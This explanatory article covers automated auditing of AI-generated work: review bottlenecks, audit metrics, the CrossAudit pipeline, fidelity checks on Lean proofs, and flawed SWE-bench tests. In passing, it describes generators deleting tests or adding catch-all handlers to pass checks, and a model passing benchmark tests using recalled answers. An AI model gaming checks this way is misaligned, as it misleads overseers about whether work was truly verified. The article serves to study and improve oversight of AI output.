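# Automated auditing of AI-assisted work: coverage, error detection and false assurance

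## Why is AI-assisted work audited by machines?

In an automated audit, computer programs or AI models check finished work and produce a list of findings and a verdict. The work can be a program, a report, a spreadsheet or a dataset. The *generator* is the AI model, or the person using one, that produced the work. The *auditor* is the AI model that then reads the work and reports problems. Ordinary code often runs alongside the auditor to test requirements that someone has specified exactly, such as a word limit or a column that must add up to a stated total. These tests are called *deterministic checks* because they give the same answer every time for the same work.

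Spell-checkers have checked work automatically for decades, and so have compilers, the programs that translate source code for a computer and reject code that breaks the rules of the language. More recently, AI models have begun to do part of the reading that a colleague used to do when reviewing a code change, a financial memo or a manuscript. This is mainly because models produce drafts much faster than people can read them, and the number of available readers grows slowly.

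### More work than people can read

The best-documented case is a mid-sized software firm where *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues traditionally read and approve before it is merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

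AI did not necessarily cause all of that. When He and colleagues compared each developer with his or her own earlier months, and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI fell to 1.46 times. The cause makes little difference to reviewers, who have to read the changes either way. Their workload also grew more than the per-developer figure suggests, because the firm's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the median pull request went from 35 lines to 61.

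At the firm He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The firm had no limits on its AI spending and a public target to hit, so they treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry. They also found no rise in the share of reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), which they take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weak evidence for any stronger claim, because developers don't revert defects they haven't noticed.

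Human review appears even sparser in open-source projects, where volunteers and companies develop code in public. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests made by a person together with an AI tool in these projects received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that code output rose in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line fell.

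The AI companies' own figures are higher but harder to check, and these companies sell the tools in question. Google reports that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share of the company's merged code written by its model Claude at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic at least explains its count, which covers lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Some of the remainder is auto-generated code that no human typed either. An outside study in *Science*, reported by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US developers on GitHub, a site that hosts much of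 the world's code. The leading labs are therefore well ahead of most programmers, and 75% or 80% is not typical.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) collects cases of the same pressure outside code, in science and law. Researchers who adopted large language models increased their preprint output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Machines already do some of the reading in these fields too, whether or not anyone decided they should. By one estimate Naito cites, 21% of the peer reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI.

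Naito writes the underlying constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year and C grows only by steady hiring, the inequality eventually fails. With load growing 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the failure by only 2.6 years. Naito presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, but the software firm fits it rather well. With 3.1 times the volume and 1.5 times the reviewers, each working the same hours, the time available per pull request falls by about half.

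### Review time caps the gain

If an expert must read every AI draft, the time AI saves depends partly on how long that review takes. OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the benchmark's 220 published tasks unaided, and 109 minutes to assess a model's draft. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the expert when only generation time is counted.

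Patwardhan and colleagues go on to model a more careful workflow. The model drafts, an expert reviews the draft, and if it falls short the expert does the task from scratch. The expected time per task is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's unaided time, and w the share of drafts that are good enough. For w they use the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's draft to a human expert's version, 39% for GPT-5. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the 90-fold speedup shrinks to 1.12. Letting the expert ask for as many fresh drafts as it takes raises the figure to 1.39.

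If the model were perfect, w would be 1 and the redo term would vanish, but the 109 minutes of review would remain. Lijo (2026) concludes in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert reviews every output, the workflow can speed up by a factor of at most 404/109, or about 3.7, however good the model is. With GPT-5's actual drafting time included, the limit is 3.56. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the speedup of the whole. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and its successors write better drafts, but this raises w without raising the limit, which depends on how long review takes.

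Both numbers behind the 3.7 are somewhat uncertain. Experts reported their own completion times, which other experts then checked. The 109 minutes is the time graders took, used as a stand-in for review by someone who has to sign off on the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they leave out the review of human work, which happens in most offices. If the unaided version needs the same 109 minutes of review, the cap rises to 513/109, or about 4.7, which is still far below 90.

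Skipping the review restores the speed but lets bad drafts through along with the good ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version, roughly 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. The section on reviewers' effort describes a model of this trade-off.

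The remaining option is to have a machine do some of the reading. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change to its codebase before the change can merge. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon", quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that staff really have no choice but to ask one copy of the company's model Astra to read what another copy produced. This is only one person's post, but it fits the situation described in this section. Naito is sceptical of this approach because an AI auditor makes errors of its own, so someone has to verify the auditor. Until they do, a person who relies on its audit to approve work "certifies what has not been reviewed".

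### The basic measures

Verifying an auditor is a matter of counting. Suppose 100 reports are audited and someone already knows which are defective. In practice hardly anyone knows this, which is why measuring an audit is hard. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective reports | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound reports | 9 | 81 | 90 |
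| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

A *flag* is a finding serious enough to mark the work as defective under the audit's rules. A remark about a clumsy sentence would normally not count. Four measures follow from the table:

- The *base rate* is the share of items that are defective before any audit: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of defective items examined that the auditor flags: 7 of 10, or 70%.
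- The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items examined that the auditor flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that point at real defects: 7 of 16, or about 44%.

Although the auditor's false-positive rate is only 10%, more than half of its flags here are wrong. Sound reports outnumber defective ones nine to one, and 10% of 90 sound reports is nine false flags. The share of flags that are wrong rises as the work improves. If the same auditor checked a batch with a base rate of 1%, only about one flag in fifteen would be real. Precision measured on one batch therefore does not carry over to a batch with a different base rate.

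A detection rate is not informative without the false-positive rate, because a useless auditor that flags everything would still detect 100% of defects. The two rates together make up the auditor's *operating point*.

If people read only the 16 reports flagged in the table, at GDPval's 109 minutes each, they spend about 29 hours instead of the 182 needed to read all 100. But the organisation then releases three defective reports, called *escaped defects*, among the 84 that all received the same clean verdict. A later section covers how far such a verdict can be trusted.

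### Two senses of coverage

When a company announces that AI now reviews all of its work, it is describing *item coverage*, the share of all pieces of work that the audit examines. *Error-type coverage* is separate and refers to the kinds of error the audit can detect.

A spell-checker run on a 200-page annual report checks every page, so its item coverage is 100%. If the total of the revenue column on page 40 is wrong, the spell-checker will miss the error on every run, because it compares words with a dictionary and does no addition. An accountant with a calculator who reads 20 pages picked at random has an item coverage of 10% and will probably miss the error too, because page 40 is unlikely to be among them. With more hours, though, the accountant could read the remaining pages and find it.

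AI auditors cover far more types of error than a spell-checker, but the limits of that coverage are harder to see. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users, had it read every code change. That is a real gain, because all of these bugs had got past strong engineers. Still, about two thirds of the bugs would have gone through even with item coverage at 100%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate with this result, so the reviewer's operating point is unknown.

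*False assurance* is more confidence in audited work than the audit's ability to detect errors justifies. Full item coverage can produce it because people take "the auditor checked every item" to mean that the auditor found every error.

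## How does an automated audit run, step by step?

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a working audit system, CrossAudit, in enough detail to follow a piece of work through it. The hypothetical example here is a small scientific result of the kind Dong uses in one study. The package contains a program, its inputs, a script that runs the program on them, a log of the run, a results file and a one-paragraph report. The program computes 0.482, and the log and results file both record this number, but the generator swaps two digits and writes 0.842 in the report.

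### One report's path through CrossAudit

The generator first commits the files to a Git repository, which keeps an identifiable snapshot of every version. All later steps read this snapshot, so nobody can change the files unnoticed during the audit.

CrossAudit then compares the vendors (the companies behind the models) that its configuration names for the generator and the auditor. If they are the same, the audit doesn't start. If the configuration leaves out the generator's vendor, the audit runs, but its record notes that the auditor's independence is unverified. This check rests on Dong's assumption that a model has a conflict of interest when it audits work from its own vendor. The paper's comparisons can't confirm that assumption, because the auditors differed in their sampling settings as well as their vendors.

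The audit next runs the set of deterministic checks that the project has chosen. The default set includes checks that structured files parse and that every local file listed as an input exists. A stricter set for science also requires units on quantities and, for every number in a report, a note giving the file and exact passage it came from. Ordinary code then compares the number with the passage. In the example, the note points to 0.482 but the report has 0.842, so the check fails. Dong sums up the principle as "the model names its evidence, and code verifies it". These checks stop a generator from stating a number with no source, and they catch swapped digits that a reader might miss. They can't establish that 0.482 was the right answer, a limit that the next section discusses.

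The auditor then reads the same files, with the check results in its prompt, and grades each finding as blocking or advisory. CrossAudit labels a finding "verified" if code produced it and can reproduce it, and "raised" if it is only a model's reading. The auditor is meant to catch faults that nobody wrote a check for. In one of Dong's pilots, every package had passed the deterministic checks, but the auditor issued a blocking finding because no file performed the run that the report described. The finding was correct, and Dong added the missing script.

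Code computes the verdict from these findings, in a fixed order:

| Deterministic checks | Auditor's most serious finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one blocking check fails | Any | Blocked |
| All pass | Blocking | Blocked or sent to a person, as the project has set |
| All pass | Advisory, or none | Passed |

If the auditor wrote the verdict itself, it could dismiss a failed check as unimportant. Under this rule, the auditor can add a reason to block but can't remove one.

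By default, blocked work goes back to the generator for at most three rounds of revision, so the two models don't trade drafts indefinitely. Because deleting a test is often the easiest way to pass it, CrossAudit rejects edits outside the files under audit. It also alerts the auditor if a revision skips a test, deletes an assertion (a line that stops the program when a condition fails) or adds a catch-all handler, which can hide errors of every kind. Dong encountered a related problem when a model reviewed the research reports behind the paper. Most of the later refusals concerned a repair made to satisfy the previous round, not the study itself.

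Once the generator has corrected the 0.842 and a round passes, CrossAudit issues a receipt. The receipt identifies the exact versions of the work and of the *rulebook*, the written instructions the auditor followed. It also contains a digest, a short fingerprint computed from all the findings and their labels. If someone later removes a finding, the fingerprint no longer matches, and an outsider can detect this by recomputing it, without trusting whoever ran the audit. A separate ledger records the cost of every model call and a fingerprint of its prompt. These records prevent a team from presenting an audit of an old draft as an audit of the final one, or a pass under lenient rules as a pass under strict ones.

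A receipt can't show that the files were the right ones to audit. In another of Dong's studies, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times because of a mix-up between two data fields. All the automated gates passed because they tested whether the program was identical in every condition of the experiment, and every condition had the same wrong program. The AI agent running the study noticed the error only when it read a rating sheet and saw a program return exactly the output that its tests supposedly rejected.

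### Did the check test the right claim?

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) start from the same kind of mistake in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, and propose a framework for checking research results that AI systems produce in bulk. Their main example is mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts, and about 42% of the top-line results in these had versions in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if it follows from the axioms.

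The framework separates the *claim*, which the author states in the paper, from the *artefact*, which a tool runs (such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script), and the *verdict*, which the tool outputs (such as "proof accepted"). A good tool reliably gets from artefact to verdict, but it doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim. An AI usually produces the artefact by translating the author's text, and Lean will accept a correct proof even if the translated theorem is the wrong one. In one documented case, the Lean version of an estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the original had m + 4. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that no algorithm can always tell when such a translation is unfaithful. If so, a better auditor can catch more unfaithful translations but can't settle every case, and a person has to make some of the decisions.

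The system first freezes the list of claims so that the AI can't swap a hard claim for an easier one. Each tool works from the frozen text, never from another tool's code, so that one tool's misreading doesn't spread to the others. Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, and stopping to ask about every ambiguity would make the audit useless at scale, so the system settles minor ambiguities by published default rules before any tool runs (for instance, natural numbers include 0). It records the rule behind each choice so that a person can review it. If one reading could be true and the other false, the system checks both as separate claims.

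Eigner and colleagues tried this on the claim that the largest value of f(x) = x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The derivative is (1 − x)·e^(−x), which is zero at x = 1, so the maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. The claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is a rounded figure. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but couldn't prove that it was the maximum, so its result was inconclusive for both readings. The paper's author still has to decide which reading was intended.

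After the tools have run, a *fidelity audit* compares the artefacts with the claims. The auditor gets the frozen claims, the source text and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of the AI that built them. The auditor translates each artefact back into plain language, then changes one hypothesis or constant at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes after a change that should have mattered, the check never used that item. The auditor logs every mismatch as a deviation, and a critical deviation halts the audit until a person decides what to do.

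The audit gives each claim one of five labels, choosing the worst when several apply. "Statement changed" ranks as worse than "not proven", which seems right to me only because readers know what to do with a failed proof but would mistake a proof of a different statement for a proof of the original.

The person's role is to state the claims at the start, review the readings that the default rules chose, rule on each open deviation, and accept or reject the final labels. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the framework finds deviations, or how much human time it saves or adds. Their trial covered two claims and stopped before the fidelity audit. One AI also wrote the formulations for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times, and the result would have looked like agreement. Eigner and colleagues suggest test sets with known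 answers as the next step.

### Several reviewers and a coordinator

Noise is a more mundane problem for companies that audit thousands of code changes a week. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company first gave a single model a code change and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

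The company now runs up to seven specialist reviewers on each change, covering areas such as security, performance, documentation and compliance with internal engineering rules. Each has a list of what to look for and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely preconditions. The specialists grade their findings as critical, warning or suggestion and pass them to a coordinator, which is a more capable model. The coordinator merges duplicates, reassesses severity and drops findings it considers speculative, trivial or wrong. If it is unsure, it can read the source code.

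The coordinator filters findings because seven reviewers together raise many false alarms, and developers who see too many of them stop reading the real findings too. Suppose the reviewers raise 50 findings, 10 of them real, and the coordinator drops 35 of the 40 false ones and 2 of the real ones. Developers now see 13 findings, 8 of them real, so precision rises from 20% to 62%. But they can't tell from the final comment that the reviewers found two other real defects.

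The real defects most likely to be lost are those that look like noise, such as a fault that appears only under a rare combination of events. Downgrading a finding can matter as much as deleting it. A critical finding blocks the merge, while an otherwise clean change with a single warning is approved with a comment, so a coordinator that downgrades one finding can turn a block into an approval. In CrossAudit, no second model can overrule a blocking finding, so every false one stops the work or takes up a person's time. Cloudflare does not report how many findings its coordinator drops, or how many of those were real.

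Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar design, in which several agents search for bugs in parallel and then verify them to remove false positives. Engineers mark less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. This is good evidence that the reported findings are mostly sound, provided engineers usually mark the bad ones. The figure doesn't measure how many real bugs the agents missed or discarded during verification.

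Some material never reaches a specialist. At Cloudflare, a change of at most ten lines normally goes to one general reviewer and the coordinator, unless a file path suggests that it concerns security. This saves money, since a small review costs 20 cents on average and a full one costs $1.68. But short changes can be dangerous. Anthropic reports a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a production service's authentication. Cloudflare's system also strips out most machine-generated files and lock files, which record the exact versions of outside code that a program uses.

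### The choices behind every audit

A team setting up an audit has to choose the auditor. CrossAudit would not run an audit set up like Anthropic's, where Claude agents review code that Claude mostly wrote. Cloudflare uses models from several vendors but assigns them by the difficulty of the job, regardless of who wrote the code.

The team also has to choose the rules and keep track of them. Cloudflare's teams can add their own review instructions in a file alongside the code. This lets the audit reflect local conventions, but two clean verdicts from different months may be based on different instructions. CrossAudit's receipts help prevent confusion between such verdicts.

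The next step is to approve or block the change. Cloudflare deliberately leans towards approval, and a human reviewer can force a change through by commenting "break glass". People did so 288 times in the first 30 days, on 0.6% of the 48,095 changes under review. The company is proud of this number, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes the system blocked. Developers can also take the less drastic step of replying "won't fix" to a finding, which the system then treats as resolved.

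Audits differ most in what they send to a person. Anthropic's reviewer never approves a change, so a human always makes that decision. CrossAudit's verdict rule can send a person the blocking findings that no deterministic check supports. Eigner and colleagues would direct people to claims with split readings, disagreeing tools or critical deviations. They admit that a claim every tool misread in the same way would not be flagged.

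Findings alone may not be enough for that person to decide. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, argue that reviewers struggle most when they don't know why someone made a change, and propose a workflow that carries this context from one stage to the next. They have not tested the workflow, but it addresses a weakness that Cloudflare reports in its own system, where the AI reviewers see the code but often lack the reasons behind its design.

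## What can explicit constraints catch, and what do they miss?

An *explicit constraint* is a requirement exact enough for ordinary code to test, such as "give electricity use in megawatt-hours" but not "explain the savings clearly". A correctly written check catches every error that breaks its constraint and no others, so its value depends on how many wrong versions of the work could still pass.

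### Seven constraints on one report

A hypothetical report on an office building gives three figures for 2025: the building used 480 MWh of electricity, this was 20% less than in 2024, and it caused 96 tonnes of CO2 emissions. A program adds up the building's meter readings to get the first figure and compares the total with 600 MWh for 2024 to get the second. For the third, it multiplies 480,000 kWh by a published emission factor of 0.2 kg of CO2 per kWh.

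The constraints in this table run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Constraint | What it requires | An error it catches that those above miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | Each field holds the right kind of value | "48O", with a letter O for the zero |
| Units | Each quantity has the expected unit | 480 kWh |
| Citations | Each cited source exists | An emission factor from a made-up government table |
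| Source tracing | Each number matches the passage it came from | A factor of 0.2 where the real table has 0.25 |
| Tests | The program gives known answers on chosen inputs | A program that divides the saving by the wrong year's total and gets 25% |
| Re-execution | A rerun on the real data gives the reported results | A results file that someone edited after the run |
| Machine-checked proof | The program meets a formal specification on every possible input | A program that skips the last meter when there is an odd number of them, which no test tried |

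Even a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the specification can be wrong. Suppose it defines a meter's consumption as the last reading minus the first. If an electrician replaced one meter in July and the new one started from zero, the total is wrong but the proof still holds. Weaker constraints are also still needed, because a proof about the program doesn't prevent someone from typing 840 instead of 480 in the report.

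The science checks in Dong's CrossAudit system cover the first four rows of the table, with the citation rule applied to input files. They also require any calculation reported as converged (settled on a stable answer) to meet its own stated threshold. Separate checks for research reports are stricter about citations than the table. They allow a report to cite only sources that the generator fetched through a controlled tool, so citing a real paper that the generator never opened fails the check.

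### Errors that agree with each other

Dong tested these checks on scientific results, using material from SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems with numeric tests written by scientists. Dong took 74 programs that passed their tests and made each into a package like the one in the previous section's example. Each package had a clean version and a faulty one.

In 49 of the faulty packages, the files disagreed with each other. For example, the report might have two digits swapped, or the results file might hold a value from another run. In the other 25, which Dong calls fabrications, the same wrong value appeared in the log, the results file and the report. It was off by either 5% or a factor of 1,000, and only the program could show that it was wrong.

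The deterministic checks flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 fabrications. Source tracing compares a number with its source, and in the fabrications the two always matched. The model auditor flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one package it calculated that a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were correct only by luck, because the auditor's calculations were wrong. Its results on the 49 inconsistent packages are weak evidence of what the model can catch alone, because its prompt included the findings of the deterministic checks.

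Re-execution flagged 70 of the 74 faulty packages, including most or all of the fabrications. In the four it missed, the correct output was so close to zero that the wrong value fell within the comparison's default tolerance. When a program is easy to rerun, rerunning it gives better evidence than a model's hand calculation. The model is more useful when a program takes weeks to run or the inputs are confidential. But Dong's packages were small enough to work through by hand, and the study doesn't show that the auditor could do the same with large ones.

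The model auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, a nominal false-positive rate of 16%. Dong had each flag examined, and 8 turned out to identify real faults in how the packages were built. Seven packages had reports that gave the wrong source for the program's inputs, naming a file when the inputs were written in the program call. Two packages, including one of those seven, listed a quantity as having no unit although its documentation gave one. The other 4 flags rested on wrong calculations or a nonexistent syntax error, so the actual false-positive rate was nearer 6%. Models made all of these judgements, and no person rated any finding.

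The deterministic checks and re-execution flagged no clean package, because Dong included a package as clean only if it passed the checks and its program reproduced the reported value. The study therefore doesn't measure how often such checks raise false alarms in ordinary use.

### Faults in tables of data

For the data study, Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows each from four physical-science tables, on concrete strength, aircraft-wing noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Each sample came with a card that explained its columns and units. Half the samples were clean, and the other 140 each had one planted fault, with 20 samples for each of seven faults.

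Before creating any samples, Dong used the cards to write a *validator*, a program that checks data against rules. It tested for values outside a stated range, negative values where none were possible, duplicate rows, placeholder values such as −999, and whole numbers in columns that should have decimals. The validator flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and none of the clean ones. The model auditor read each table four times and flagged 65 of the faulty tables and 4 clean ones, a detection rate of 46% at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables, or 80%, at the same false-positive rate.

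Dong's totals imply this split by type of fault:

| Planted fault | Faulty tables | Validator | Model auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated values, −999 placeholders or rounding | 60 | 60 | Fewer than 60 |
| Duplicated rows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Mixed units or swapped columns | 40 | 12 | At least 20 |
| Target values shuffled between rows | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The validator's lead over the auditor, 92 to 65, mostly reflects this choice of faults. The validator had a rule for four of the seven, so it caught those 80 tables by design. It caught mixed units and swapped columns only when they broke another rule, such as a range limit. The auditor did better on these faults because it could use the meaning of the columns. In one superconductor table, it flagged a mean radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres. Dong had converted only that cell to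 ångströms, a unit 100 times larger.

The auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows. Finding duplicates requires comparing each row with every other one, which is easy for code but apparently hard for a model reading a page of numbers. Neither auditor caught any of the 20 tables with shuffled targets. The target is the column that an analysis tries to predict, such as the strength of the concrete. After the shuffle, every strength was still plausible and in range, but many belonged to a different mixture. To notice this, an auditor would have to calculate how strength normally varies with the ingredients and look for rows that don't fit. Both auditors also missed 8 tables with mixed units or swapped columns, which brought the number missed by both to 28.

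All 4 flags on clean tables were requests for fuller descriptions of the columns on one card. A weaker model, which had written the programs in Dong's other studies, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. At least 48 of these flags included a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong row count, so code should do any counting.

### Tests that reject correct work

Some of the best evidence on faulty constraints comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models try to fix real issues in open-source Python projects. Each problem has two sets of tests, which the model doesn't see. The first set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 whose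 tests seemed fair, a set it called SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review left many faults in place. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One description included only a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

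The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the full set may contain more because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Because the audit covered only problems the model often failed, it was also poorly suited to finding tests so lenient that wrong fixes pass.

Unfair tests can also reward a model for having seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, and that information helped it pass.

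OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review marked 249 as broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the count may miss some broken ones.

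The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that checked too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. This may be because a missing test, unlike one that is too strict, doesn't produce a failed attempt to examine.

These benchmarks have had far more scrutiny than the tests at an ordinary company. In an automated audit, a test that wrongly rejects work can introduce errors as well as raise a false alarm. CrossAudit sends blocked work back to the generator for revision, and a generator that keeps revising to satisfy a wrong test may make correct work incorrect.

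### Tests that accept incomplete work

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review of the code. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time on average. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, on tasks that took people 1.3 hours to do from scratch.

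METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a much larger sample of 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark's tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

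Maintainers rejected some changes because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others because of poor style or a failure to follow the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half contained bugs. Whether style and convention problems count as defects depends on what the audit is for. They matter in a project that volunteers will maintain for ten years, but a company that only needs a script to run once can ignore them.

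METR's comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because they could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and METR notes that later models might perform differently.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding of widespread unfair tests, but METR's sample is small and wasn't limited to the hardest problems. An unfair test can also reject a change that is wrong for some other reason.

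Adding tests catches more errors, but not all of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong fixes that had passed the existing tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks used to train AI models. The researchers wrote 493 new tests for 143 tasks, and these tests rejected 264 of the wrong fixes (55%). Another 81 tasks with wrong fixes got no new tests, mostly because they had no correct fix other than the official one. The researchers needed a second correct fix to show that a new test was fair, since a test that accepts only the official fix may be too strict.

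### What a proof assistant certifies

A test suite tries a limited number of inputs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, therefore calls test suites "incomplete by construction". A proof can cover every input, but it only shows that the program meets a formal statement of what it should do.

A proof assistant could have a bug, but Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that a false result would get through only if the AI's faulty proof happened to exploit a bug nobody had found. Cook thinks it far more likely that someone proves the wrong thing. While working on Amazon's drone programme, he looked at collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. Its guarantee held if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

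The formal statement can go wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Suppose someone used natural numbers to define the office building's saving as 2024 consumption minus 2025 consumption. If consumption rose, Lean would accept a proof that the saving was zero. A statement can also rest on assumptions that nothing satisfies. Any conclusion follows from the assumption that a meter reading is both above 10 and below 5, so a valid proof that uses it establishes nothing about real readings.

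OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 are the current large-scale case. Roughly 42% of their top-line results have Lean versions. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't need to check those formal proofs line by line, but someone still has to read each formal statement, and every definition it depends on, and decide whether it is the theorem the manuscript announces. Skipping the proof saves a lot of work when the statement takes a few lines and the proof takes dozens of pages.

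Such a reader has to notice details like the mismatch Eigner and colleagues describe, where the Lean version has m + 5 derivatives and the original has m + 4. If the theorem assumes that those derivatives exist, the Lean version is weaker than the original because it covers fewer functions. Lean also can't confirm that a result is new, or that it settles the problem the manuscript says it does. The main results without Lean versions need to be checked by other means.

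Formal proof has been too laborious for most work, though Cook expects it to become practical if AI can write the proofs. Some problems have an easier alternative that he calls a *certificate*, a way of checking an answer that takes far less effort than finding it. For example, a program can check a claimed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. This confirms the solution without anyone having to trust how the AI found it, but someone must still have written down the right equation.

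### Rules in code and rules in prose

Code enforces all the constraints described so far. Teams also give AI models rules in ordinary language, often in an *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an AI coding agent reads when it works on a project. A rule in this file such as "never edit the production database" makes the edit less likely, but the model may overlook or misread it. A database permission that refuses the edit constrains what the agent can do even then.

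It is also harder to check whether the rule itself is right. A mistyped command in code will often make a test fail, but an outdated command in an instruction file causes no failure until an agent tries to follow it. Review by a person or a model is usually the only safeguard. Yang, He and Zhou describe one file with a rule that agents should build with a version of the Go programming language that did not yet exist when the rule was written.

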